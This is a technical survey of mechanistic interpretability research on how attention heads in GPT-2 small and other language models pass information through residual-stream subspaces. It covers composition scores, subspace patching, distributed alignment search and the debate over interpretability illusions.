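The wiring diagram shows the 20 highest-scoring pairs each for queries, keys and values. For keys, it connects the previous-token heads 4.11 and 5.6 to induction heads. For queries, it connects the inhibition head 8.10 to the name-mover 9.6 and to two backup name-movers. Both sets of connections match the known circuits. For values, only one of the 20 connections joins two heads with known roles.

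The diagram also has a hub, head 4.7. Many earlier heads write into its value subspace, and many later heads have key subspaces that overlap with its write subspace. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that it attends mainly to its own position, so it mainly reads and writes at the same token. They suggest that it relays what earlier heads wrote, but they leave open what this adds, given that later heads can read those writes from the stream directly.

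Across all pairs, the projection kernel and the composition score give similar rankings, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3 per cent of either score, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19, so the list of strongest connections depends heavily on which score a researcher uses.

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested how well each score ranks pairs containing the 36 heads with known roles in the indirect-object task. They used average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and roughly 0.25 for a random one, since a quarter of all heads have such roles. The projection kernel reached 0.45 for queries, 0.45 for keys and 0.29 for values, while the composition score reached 0.23, 0.35 and 0.22. The projection kernel also did better on average in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. These results favour the projection kernel for finding heads in that circuit,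 but the other heads may have strong connections that serve other tasks.

Both surveys treat a head as one unit, which can merge separate channels. Bushnaq and colleagues used their rank-one pieces to find that previous-token behaviour in their small language model uses non-overlapping subspaces in the OV circuit. A single score for a pair of heads cannot show this separation.

### Which connections a prompt uses

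A survey of weights shows what a reader could receive, not what it does receive on a given input. Wang acknowledges this limitation, and the interventions only partly overcome it. Removing the 30-head group shows that copying depends on those heads. But removing a head cuts off everything it sends to every reader, so the damage cannot be attributed to the connections that define the group. (A related experiment deletes a two-dimensional subspace, which likewise affects all its readers at once.)

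Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, measured connections on particular prompts instead. They run the model once, hold its attention patterns and neuron activations fixed, and divide credit for any head's output among earlier components according to how much each contributed to that head's queries, keys and values. On 100 indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small, they compared the resulting rankings with the circuit that earlier interventions had established. The last column shows how often the expected kind of head appears anywhere in the ranking.

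| Reader | Input | Expected writer | Median rank | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name-mover | queries | inhibition head | 1 | 100% |
| Name-mover | keys | inhibition head | 10 | 48% |
| Inhibition head | values | duplicate-token head | 1 | 95% |
| Inhibition head | values | induction head | 2 | 96% |
| Induction head | keys | previous-token head | 3 | 98% |

The method therefore finds both the right heads and the right kind of composition. The inhibition heads affect the name-movers' queries much more than their keys, as the original study of the circuit concluded.

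These rankings leave out layer 0, whose heads receive a lot of credit on every prompt. To test whether these heads contribute to the task, Chen and colleagues used matching prompts in which no name occurs twice. Duplicate-token head 3.0 supplied 4.4 per cent of the credit going into the inhibition heads on the original prompts, but 0.2 per cent on the new ones. Head 4.11's share of the credit going into the induction heads fell from 2.9 to 0.5 per cent. Layer-0 heads appeared in the rankings as often as before. Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads act like a constant bias, so a large contribution on one prompt is not evidence that a connection serves the task.

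This control requires a version of the prompt without the task. Chen and colleagues had no such prompt for a second known circuit, which completes phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They again found the expected connections near the top of the ranking after excluding layer-0 components, but could not separate the connections specific to the task from the constant ones.

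The connection from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads appears in the prompt-based rankings and both weight surveys. The connection from duplicate-token heads to the values of inhibition heads ranks first on indirect-object prompts but is missing from the wiring diagram, so low overlap between two heads' weights doesn't rule out a working channel.

Heads in layer 0 tend to write to subspaces that overlap little with those read by heads in layers 1 to 7, yet much of the input to induction heads in those layers is attributed to them. Both results can be correct because the composition score divides out the overall size of a head's weights, and a large enough write can have a substantial effect even through a small overlap.

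Chen and colleagues also compared measured contributions with interventions in five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Over 1,000 sentences, they summed each component's contributions to all later attention heads and, separately, to all later MLPs. They then subtracted the component's output from the input of one type of reader while the other type still received it. Among components in the same layer, the rank correlation between contribution and the damage from this subtraction averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs.

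This is the broadest evidence that contributions measured this way predict real effects. The correlations may be somewhat inflated, because the test used five components per layer that Chen and colleagues chose to cover the whole range of scores. The scores also depend on activations, so the result does not validate surveys based on weights alone. Each intervention cuts a component off from every later attention layer or every later MLP, so it cannot show whether a particular writer communicates with a particular reader.

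## Testing whether a subspace carries information

Testing a single channel instead of a whole head requires changing only the part of the residual stream that lies in one subspace. Even then, the claim that the subspace carries the variable can mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The subspace could carry a signal | The writer's output matrix and the reader's input matrix overlap there more than chance predicts |
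| A variable can be decoded from it | A simple classifier, called a probe, predicts the variable on new inputs from the stream's projection onto the subspace |
| Changing it changes behaviour | The model's predictions change after an intervention on the subspace |
| The model uses it to pass the variable | On ordinary inputs, the writer changes the subspace when the variable changes, and the reader responds to that change |

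A subspace can meet the first three conditions without meeting the last. Large virtual weights may connect components that are never active together, and a probe may find a variable that no later component reads. An intervention can also create a signal that the reading component never receives in ordinary use.

### Removing or replacing part of the stream

If the columns of a $d$ by $k$ matrix $V$ form an orthonormal basis for the subspace, then the matrix $P = VV^T$ projects any vector onto the subspace.

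Projection ablation removes whatever the stream $x$ contains there, or replaces it with its average:

$$x' = x - Px \qquad \text{or} \qquad x' = x - P(x - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average stream vector. Suppose a model writes either 9 or 11 along a direction. Deleting this component gives the readers a 0, a value they never otherwise encounter, and any damage may come from that alone. Substituting the average, 10, removes only the difference between the two cases. Ablation can show that the model needs something in the subspace, but not which variable it needs.

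Subspace patching runs the model on prompt $B$ but takes the part of the stream in the subspace from a run on prompt $A$:

$$x_B' = x_B + P\,(x_A - x_B).$$

If $x_B = (3, 4, 5)$, $x_A = (7, 1, 2)$ and the subspace is the second axis, the result is $(3, 1, 5)$, where only the second coordinate comes from $x_A$. When the prompts differ in only one variable, a shift towards the answer for $A$ can be attributed to that variable. If $P$ is the identity matrix, the formula replaces the whole vector, which is ordinary activation patching.

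Both interventions change what every later component reads. Path patching, which Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes as building on the same logic as activation patching, changes the input of a single reader. Let $w_i^A$ and $w_i^B$ be what the writer adds at position $i$ on the two prompts. For the direct path, the reader receives

$$x_i^B + P\,(w_i^A - w_i^B),$$

while all other components still receive $x_i^B$. The usual method takes $P$ to be the identity, and a smaller $P$ tests one subspace within the connection. In the indirect-object circuit, the writer could be an inhibition head, the reader a name-mover's queries, and $P$ the projection onto the directions thought to hold the position signal. This is the most direct test of whether the model uses a channel, because it fixes the writer, the subspace and the reader.

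### Learning the subspace

These formulas need a subspace to start from. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, learns one by gradient descent. For the indirect-object task it could work like this:

1. Write down an algorithm with an intermediate variable. For example: determine whether the repeated name comes first or second, then output the other name.
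2. Choose a layer, a token position and a dimension $k$, and start with a random $V$.
3. Take a base prompt $b$ and a source prompt $s$. Work out the answer $y$ that the algorithm would give on $b$ if the variable had its value from $s$.
4. Patch the subspace from $s$ into $b$, and adjust $V$ to make $y$ more likely. The model's own weights stay fixed.

Over many pairs of prompts, the search minimises

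$$\mathcal{L}(V) = -\sum_{(b,\,s)} \log p\big(y \,\big|\, b,\; x_b + VV^T(x_s - x_b)\big).$$

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs on which the patched model outputs $y$. DAS requires choosing $k$ in advance, but Boundless DAS, a variant from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns how many dimensions to replace.

The original experiments found perfect alignments for two variables: whether two things are equal, and whether one word's meaning implies another's. But the subspace for implication turned out to split into representations of the individual words, so its perfect score did not show that the network stored implication as a single variable.

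The score has this limit because it uses only the algorithm's output and ignores its internal variables and mechanism, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) finds that such explanations are not unique, since many algorithms can align with the same network. High accuracy therefore supports the claim that changing a subspace changes behaviour predictably, but not yet the claim that the model uses that subspace.

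### A patch that creates its own signal

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a patch can succeed on a subspace that the model does not use. Suppose a component's activation is $(1, 0)$ or $(-1, 0)$, depending on some variable, and a reader sees only the second coordinate. That coordinate is always 0, so the reader never learns the variable. Now patch the first activation with the second along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$. Their projections onto $v$ are $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$, which gives

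$$(1, 0) + \Big({-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}} - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\Big)\,\tfrac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt2} = (1, 0) - (1, 1) = (0, -1).$$

The reader now receives −1 instead of 0, and the model's behaviour can change.

The diagonal combines two unrelated directions. The first axis distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on the reader, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. They call the second axis dormant because it can affect the reader but does not vary on ordinary inputs. Patching along either axis alone does not affect the reader. Patching along the diagonal uses the variation on the first axis to move the activation along the second.

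A probe can recover the variable from the diagonal, the reader responds to the diagonal, and patching it changes behaviour, but the model does not use it. Replacing the whole activation shows this, because it changes the reader's input by $R(x_A - x_B) = 0$, while patching only the diagonal changes that input by $RP(x_A - x_B) = -1$.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLP layers between a writer and a reader, even layers that contribute nothing to the task. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, but the stream has only 768 dimensions, so the MLP's output matrix maps at least 2,304 independent directions of neuron activation to zero. Activations along some of these directions are likely to vary with the variable, because the layer reads the writer's signal from the stream. The layer can also write in every direction of the stream, so some pattern of neuron activations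 would imitate the signal.

### The indirect-object experiments

To test this in GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues looked for a single direction that encodes whether the repeated name comes first or second. They ran DAS at the last token on the neuron activations of the layer-8 MLP (counting from zero), which earlier work had found to contribute little, and on the residual stream after that layer. Both places are between the inhibition heads and the name-movers. They also used a gradient, without DAS, to calculate the stream direction that most strongly shifts the name-movers' attention from one name to the other.

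The prompts in each pair differed only in the order of the names. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed and how often the model then gave the wrong name. A patch that removed more than 100 per cent of the difference made the model prefer the wrong name on average.

| What the patch replaced | Logit difference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
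| MLP direction from DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part that the MLP's output matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part that it ignores | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Stream direction from DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that the name-movers' queries read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Only the part that they ignore | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Stream direction from the gradient | 111.5% | 45.1% |

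Patching the MLP direction removed almost half of the logit difference, but patching the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right answer. Removing the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores also eliminated most of its effect. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the test sentences used different names, objects and templates from the training sentences. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so the existence of such a direction is weak evidence about what the MLP has learned.

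The stream direction passed the same checks. Projecting it onto the 192 dimensions that the three name-movers' queries read keeps 91 per cent of its length, compared with about 50 per cent for a random direction. Its cosine with the gradient direction is 0.78, while random directions typically have cosines around 0.03. The inhibition heads also write to it, as the known circuit predicts.

Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream. Everything written at a position passes through the stream, so no signal from an earlier component can bypass the patch. But each component reads only a minority of the stream's directions, so a patch can still mix those with directions the component doesn't read.

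"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" also reports a stronger form of the MLP effect for facts. In the much larger GPT-2 XL, patching one direction in an MLP could make the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect vanished after removing the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. The paper also shows that these patches are closely related to rank-one weight edits, a known way to change what a model recalls. Such an edit can therefore succeed in a layer that never stored the fact.

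### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The directions in which activations vary across inputs need not be orthogonal to the next matrix's null space (the directions it ignores). A faithful representation will therefore usually have a component in the null space, and they see no error in a patch that uses it.

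Wu and colleagues argue that the test can reject even a direction that Makelov and colleagues consider correct. In one example, a network turns an input $x$ into the hidden vector $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, so the output equals $x$. Makelov and colleagues treat the third coordinate as the true carrier of $x$. Patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 5. The output weights read only the $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ part of this direction, and when Wu and colleagues patch with that vector, the output is only 1.8.

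This calculation depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Subspace patching uses a vector of length one, which turns the hidden vector into $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and gives an output of $3.2 + 1.8 = 5$, with no loss. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the original code rescales the vectors, but say that rescaling makes the loss larger. The example therefore does not show that the test fails, although their general point about null spaces does not depend on the example.

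A better objection is that, in the same network, the supposedly illusory direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ accounts for the entire output. Along this direction, the hidden vector has a component of $x/\sqrt2$ and the output weights have a component of $\sqrt2$, so their product is $x$. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions. Calling only one of them faithful assumes that the original neurons are the right units.

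Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments. They interpret an accuracy of 4.2 per cent as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 small solves 91.6 per cent of the examples and their own work on another model routinely reached about 85 per cent. They also object to the logit measure, because if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components in this circuit contribute to the answer, so one that accounts for half of the logit difference is important, and three such components together would change the answer.

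Wu and colleagues point out that in the experiments with facts, each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. Training may therefore have found a direction that only makes the model return the source prompt's answer. This is a serious weakness, but it does not apply to the indirect-object results.

Wu and colleagues reran the indirect-object experiment and obtained nearly the same accuracies, 4 per cent for the MLP and 70 per cent for the stream. The two sides still disagree about how to describe the MLP. In the two-dimensional example, the diagonal contributes $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$ to the reader's input, and the direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$ always contributes the opposite amount. One can describe the component as holding two signals that cancel or as sending no signal. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour on ordinary inputs.

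Makelov and colleagues prefer the second description. They find it implausible that every MLP between two communicating components contains signals that cancel exactly. Wu and colleagues would consider a well-supported case of such signals a discovery about the network's causal structure. The view of Makelov and colleagues seems more useful for the narrower question of whether a writer passes information to a reader, because the reader receives no information from signals that always cancel before they reach it.

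### If the variable is not stored linearly

DAS assumes that a variable occupies a linear subspace. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens without this assumption. Its method passes the activation through any invertible function, replaces some of the resulting coordinates, and applies the inverse.

They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that there are at most countably many inputs, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that activations in every layer can produce every possible output. The network also needs enough room for the algorithm's variables.

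Intuitively, different inputs produce different activations, so a flexible enough function can act as a lookup table. It identifies both inputs from their activations, computes the algorithm's answer, and returns an activation that produces that answer. The test then attributes to the model a computation that the function performed.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed that such functions can be learned in experiments with the indirect-object task and Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible functions reached nearly perfect accuracy at every stage, including before any training. These functions also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest models, which never learn the task. The accuracy of linear maps followed the largest model's own performance much more closely and was nearly perfect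 only once training was complete. Even so, it sometimes exceeded the model's, so a linear map may also learn part of the task itself.

The flexible functions had low accuracy when the training and test sentences had no names in common. An alignment that works only for names seen in training is weak evidence about the model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) likewise argues that researchers should judge proposed mappings by how well they generalise and predict.

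Limiting the search to linear subspaces therefore makes the test informative, but it assumes that the feature is linear, which the test does not establish. Sutter and colleagues advise making this assumption only where there is reason to believe it.

Part of the reason is that a component reads the residual stream by multiplying it by a fixed matrix, so everything it receives through that matrix lies in a linear subspace, however the variable's values are arranged there. For example, a model could place the days of the week on a circle in two dimensions. No single direction would identify every day, but patching both dimensions would transfer the day. The architecture does not ensure that this subspace is small or separate from those of other variables.

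*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a linear map can make a feature appear to control an output it doesn't affect. It describes a model that stores the gender of a sentence's subject but doesn't use it to choose between "is" and "are". Suppose the first coordinate is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the second is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Patching only the component along the diagonal $(1, 1)$ from "woman", $(2, -1)$, into "man", $(-2, -1)$, gives $(0, 1)$. The second coordinate is now 1, so the verb becomes plural, although both subjects are singular.

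The direction for number is active in ordinary use, unlike the dormant direction in the earlier example, so searching for dormant directions would not detect the problem. Replacing the whole vector would reveal it, because number stays at −1. Sutter and colleagues used DAS to find such features in two real tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

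*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that a linear edit is a projection, so researchers can compare its size with the changes that ordinary patches produce. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) distinguishes agreement under intervention from knowing where the network represents each variable. Locating the variables requires a further condition that assigns each one its own part of the network.

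### Controls for a convincing test

Intervening on random subspaces of the same dimension provides a baseline for the effect of intervening on the chosen subspace. A random two-dimensional subspace of GPT-2 small's residual stream contains on average only 0.26 per cent of the stream's squared length, while the chosen subspace may contain far more, so the random interventions should also match the size of the change made in the chosen subspace.

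Distributed alignment search (DAS) needs a stricter control because it searches for the most effective subspace. Researchers can repeat the search on an untrained model, or for a variable the model should not use, and test every result on new names and sentence templates. If the control searches succeed as well as the original, the original result is weak evidence about the trained model.

The same intervention should also leave the model's predictions on most unrelated text unaffected. If prediction loss rises everywhere, the subspace may matter for the task only because many components depend on it for many purposes. If loss rises on only some unrelated text, the subspace may still be a channel that other tasks also use, but it does not serve this task alone.

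The patching result should agree with the weights of a particular writer and reader. When the variable changes, the change in the writer's output, $w^A - w^B$, should lie largely in the subspace. The reader's response to the part in the subspace, $RP(w^A - w^B)$, should be close to its response to the whole change, $R(w^A - w^B)$. In the example with the disconnected and dormant directions, the patch fails this test because the reader responds to the part in the subspace but not to the whole change.

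Finally, a small effect on the output does not show that a subspace is unused, because other heads may compensate, as the backup heads do for the name-movers, or the variable may have a second copy elsewhere. It helps to measure the reader's immediate response, such as its attention scores, and to remove suspected copies together. One can then measure the output with the other later components held at their original values, which isolates the path through the reader, and again with all of them recomputed, which gives the effect in the working model.

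## Channels between particular attention heads

The indirect-object circuit is a good place to look for channels, because earlier interventions had established which heads pass information to which. Merullo and colleagues asked whether the weights of GPT-2 small reveal the directions along which the information travels. They examined one kind of link for each kind of composition:

- **Queries:** from the inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 to the name-mover 9.9.
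- **Values:** from the duplicate-token head 3.0 to the inhibition heads.
- **Keys:** from the previous-token head 4.11 to the induction head 5.5.

They found narrow channels for queries and values, but not for keys.

### From whole heads to single components

Composition scores between whole heads were not reliably higher for pairs that interact in the circuit than for pairs with a random head. Merullo and colleagues therefore split each writing head's OV matrix into its 64 singular components and scored each component separately. They number the components from zero in order of strength, so 8.6.2 is component 2 of head 8.6.

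If the reader's matrix is $R$ and the component is $\sigma_k u_k v_k^T$, its strength $\sigma_k$ cancels and the score is

$$c_k = \frac{\|R\,u_k\|}{\|R\|_F}.$$

The squared score of the whole head is the average of the squared $c_k$, weighted by $\sigma_k^2$. A narrow channel can disappear in this average. Suppose all 64 components are equally strong, and 63 of them score 0.036 (the chance level in GPT-2 small) while one scores 0.2. The whole head then scores only 0.044.

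Component 8.6.2 scored five standard deviations above the average for its head when paired with the name-mover 9.9. Each of the other inhibition heads also had one dominant component. In head 3.0, components 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 stood out as writers to the inhibition heads. On long sequences of random tokens, their directions separated tokens that had occurred before from new ones quite well.

To test whether the inhibition components mattered, Merullo and colleagues defined an inhibition score as the name-mover's attention to the indirect object ("Mary") minus its attention to the first mention of the subject ("John"). The score ranges from 1, when all attention goes to "Mary", to −1, when it all goes to "John". Removing the highest-scoring component from a single inhibition head generally lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14 per cent, but had little effect in head 7.3. Each edit removed only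 one of 64 components from one of four heads that do similar work.

A second experiment kept one component in each inhibition head and removed the other 63. The inhibition score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 when the remaining component was the one with the highest composition score, and to 0.04 when it was the one with the largest singular value. So the directions in which these heads can write most strongly do not carry the inhibition signal.

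The decomposed scores also make it easier to find a circuit's heads without running the model. Starting from component 7.9.6, Merullo and colleagues looked for earlier heads that write to the subspace it reads from and later heads that read from the subspace it writes to. Many heads from the indirect-object circuit stood out, although the researchers judged this by eye.

However, a high score does not show what a connection is for. The component with the highest score for the name-mover 9.9 is 8.3.0, which belongs to a head outside the known circuit. Removing it changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 seems to attend to words that could plausibly come next. In sentences such as "I saw the book. I am reading the", it gave the noun about 35 per cent of its attention when the noun suited the verb and about 5 per cent when it did not. Adding a large multiple of 8.3.0's output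 direction to the residual stream raised the name-mover's attention to the token that head 8.3 had attended to, but only from 9 to 12 per cent on average, and not in every example.

### What the inhibition channel carries

A single component can write only along one line, so an experimenter can set its signal to any value by choosing a point on that line. Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of the output direction of 8.10.1, so nothing the head read from the prompt could reach the name-mover through that output. They used 200 prompts, half with the indirect object first and half with the subject first.

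Lowering the multiple turned the name-mover's attention away from the first name, and raising it turned attention away from the second, regardless of which name was the right answer. The direction therefore encodes a name's position in the order, not its identity. The same intervention on randomly chosen heads, or with component 8.3.0, did not have this effect.

The duplicate-token channel allows similar control one step earlier. Merullo and colleagues added vectors from the two-dimensional space of 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 to the residual stream at one of the two names, just before the inhibition heads. This changed which name the name-mover avoided, depending on the vector's sign and the name they chose. The signal at a name's own position encodes whether the name is a duplicate, and at the end of the sentence the inhibition heads turn this into a signal about position.

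These experiments use values that the model might never produce on its own, and patching a direction can create a signal that the reading head does not normally receive. Merullo and colleagues therefore also swapped the inhibition signals between pairs of prompts that differed only slightly. This removed 97.5 per cent of the logit difference and changed the answer in 35 per cent of cases. Patching the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues had obtained from a gradient removed 111.5 per cent of the logit difference and changed the answer in 45.1 per cent of cases.

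The somewhat weaker effect is still good evidence, because Merullo and colleagues selected their directions by composition score rather than optimising them for the patch. The inhibition heads can write along these directions, and the name-mover's query matrix responds to them unusually strongly. But the channel probably does not carry the whole signal, since distributed alignment search had found a stream direction that changed 74.8 per cent of answers.

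Pythia-160m contains a similar mechanism. Using path patching, Merullo and colleagues found one inhibition head, 6.6, that affects a name-mover head, 9.5. A single component of the inhibition head, 6.6.2, dominates the inhibition signal. An induction head, 4.11 (unrelated to head 4.11 in GPT-2), has a high V-composition score with this component. Adding the component from the fully trained model to the inhibition head at earlier training checkpoints strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened inhibition. Pythia's rotary position encoding prevented them from computing Q- and K-composition scores in the same way, so the evidence from weights is less complete than in GPT-2.

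### A position index for lists

On ordinary web text, the inhibition heads are mainly active in lists and other places where the model should avoid repetition. After "serotonin, dopamine, and", for example, they attend to the items already named. Merullo and colleagues designed a task to test whether the inhibition channel can distinguish more than two positions. Each prompt names 3 to 20 objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must supply the missing one. The researchers generated 250 prompts for each list length.

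GPT-2 small gets worse at the task as the list grows and tends to choose the last item whether or not it is correct. Scaling one inhibition component could direct the name-mover to the first or the last item, but not to each item in between. The researchers therefore varied three components together, apparently one each from heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. (The paper prints the third as 8.6.10, but its other experiments use 8.10.1.) They left out head 7.3 because its effect was weak and three dimensions are easier to plot.

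They tried every combination of values from −100 to 100 in steps of 10, which gives 9,261 points in the three-dimensional space. At each point they recorded which item received most of the name-mover's attention on average. One region of the space corresponded to the first item, another to the last, and each additional item took up a wedge between them. With about nine or ten items, the wedges became small and began to break up.

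Merullo and colleagues then set the three components to values from the region for the correct item. With three items, accuracy rose from 64 to 86 per cent. With eight items, it rose to about 51 per cent, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four items.

The intervention supplies the position of the correct answer, which the model must otherwise compute. The gain therefore shows that the name-mover can use the correct index when it receives it. This supports the explanation that the unmodified model often sets the index badly, but does not show how the model computes the index. The crowding of the regions fits the decline on longer lists, although other parts of the computation may also become harder as lists grow. Larger models, including Pythia-6.9B, also fail on longer lists, but Merullo and colleagues did not test whether those models use the same mechanism.

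### No dominant component for induction

The link between previous-token and induction heads was the first known example of composition. Using component scores, Merullo and colleagues did not find a narrow channel between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, because no component stood out from the rest.

Scores for whole heads are high for this kind of pair, and both weight surveys of GPT-2 small found this for head 4.11. In a two-layer attention-only model, Yamagiwa and colleagues found high projection kernels for the links from two previous-token heads to the main induction head, and low kernels for the other pairs they compared. The composition score was high for only one of the two links.

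These results are consistent with there being no dominant component. If a writer has 64 equally strong components that each score 0.06, the whole head also scores 0.06. That is well above the 0.044 of the head with one outstanding component, even though no component stands out. Scores for single components are useful for finding narrow channels, while scores for whole heads are better for finding broad ones.

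Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, found evidence of a broad channel that many heads share. They first trained a model with two single-head attention layers and a residual stream of width 64 to copy repeated sequences. After about 2,000 training steps, the model abruptly began to copy sequences that were longer than those in training and had a different distribution of tokens. At the same time, the ten strongest output directions of the first head aligned with the ten strongest key directions of the second.

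Song and colleagues measured this alignment by the largest cosine between the two subspaces. This measure is lenient, because two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space have a largest cosine of about 0.7. However, the score rose well above its level at the start of training, and a measure that averages over all ten directions gave similar results.

They then looked for a common subspace in GPT-2 and several larger models, most with 7 to 11 billion parameters. They stacked the QK matrices of a model's main induction heads and took the strongest key directions of the result, which span what they call the bridge subspace. They kept 50 directions in GPT-2 and a twentieth of the stream's width in the other models (about 205 directions in Llama 2 7B).

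Two interventions tested it on sequences of random tokens that occur three times:

- **Exchanging matrices.** Shuffling the QK matrices among the induction heads changed the probability of the right token only mildly. Replacing them with QK matrices from random other heads reduced it much more. Shuffling and replacing the OV matrices of previous-token heads had the same effects.
- **Restricting what heads read.** In a quarter of all attention heads, they restricted the key side of the QK matrix to the bridge subspace. The model lost little accuracy. When they instead removed the bridge subspace and kept everything else, accuracy fell heavily.

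On average, about seven induction heads passed the screening for these experiments. In GPT-2, seven heads could read keys from up to $7 \cdot 64 = 448$ dimensions, so a shared 50-dimensional space is a substantial restriction. The exchange of OV matrices is also evidence that different previous-token heads write in ways that the same induction heads can use.

The second intervention is less specific because it removes everything in the bridge subspace from the keys of the edited heads, whichever component wrote it. Song and colleagues also derived the subspace from the readers alone, so signals from previous-token heads may not account for all of the loss of accuracy. For models with rotary encoding, their analysis uses the QK matrix for a distance of zero, though larger distances gave similar results in the small model.

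They also removed whole induction heads from models of up to 70 billion parameters. Removing 250 of the 5,120 heads in Llama 3 70B lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 89 to 51 per cent, compared with 87 per cent after removing random heads. This is evidence that induction heads matter in large models, but it does not test the channels through which they receive input.

The channels may differ because they have to carry different amounts of information. The inhibition signal for two names only has to distinguish between two positions, while an induction head has to match the current token with the same token among thousands of possibilities.

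A one-dimensional channel cannot match every token with itself. The attention score would be a product $f(\text{current token}) \cdot g(\text{preceding token})$, so for every current token with a positive $f$, the head would attend most to the position with the largest $g$, whichever token that was. Two dimensions are enough in principle, because every token can have its own point on a circle and score highest with itself. But with GPT-2's 50,257 tokens spaced evenly, a token's score with itself would exceed its score with its nearest neighbour by less than one part in a hundred million. In 64 dimensions, random directions typically have cosines of about ±0.125, so the right token stands out.

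This explanation is an inference. The closest supporting evidence is in Franco and Crovella's *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024). They report that the duplicate-token head 3.0, which also has to match identical tokens, uses a broad set of its QK matrix's singular components, whereas the inhibition head 8.6 regularly uses about six. They attribute the breadth to the need to compare all of a token's dimensions. But this concerns how head 3.0 computes its attention, not what a previous-token head writes into another head's keys. Head 3.0's output to the inhibition heads depends mainly on two components, even though its own matching depends on many.

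Another possible explanation is that a narrow channel is spread over several of a writer's components and stands out in none of them. This can happen when the components have almost the same strength, because the singular value decomposition's choice of directions among them is then nearly arbitrary. One could test both explanations by gradually reducing the number of dimensions through which an induction head reads and counting how many tokens it can still match. Song and colleagues fixed the number at 50 in advance, so it is not an estimate of the minimum.

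### Signals on individual prompts

Merullo and colleagues selected their components by hand and used the same ones for every prompt. Franco and Crovella select components automatically for each prompt, and they decompose the reader instead of the writer. Each singular component of the reader's QK matrix contributes one number to its attention score:

$$x_i^T W_{QK}\,x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j).$$

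They add a coordinate to the stream to account for the biases. They treat the largest set of contributions whose sum is zero or less as noise, and the rest as the signal. For example, if the contributions are 10, 7, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the last four add up to −1 and count as noise. The signal is the 10 and the 7, whose sum of 17 is close to the full score of 16.

They applied this to GPT-2 small on 256 indirect-object prompts, considering only cases where a head gave more than half of its attention to one token other than the first. The signal usually contained 20 or fewer of the 64 components, often just two or three. It also contained few components on 256 excerpts of unrelated text.

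The small number of components is weak evidence by itself, because the selection rule tends to produce small numbers. Suppose the 64 contributions were random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they added up to 8, which is one standard deviation above the mean for such a total. The four or five largest would usually be enough to account for the whole score. Stronger evidence is that a head tends to use the same components on different prompts, and a different set when it is not attending to a token.

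*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) addresses the same doubt with a toy model whose features are known. It reports that attention in this model depends on only a few singular components when at least one relevant pair of features is present, and not otherwise. In the Pythia heads that take part in the indirect-object task, attention generally depended on fewer components as training progressed.

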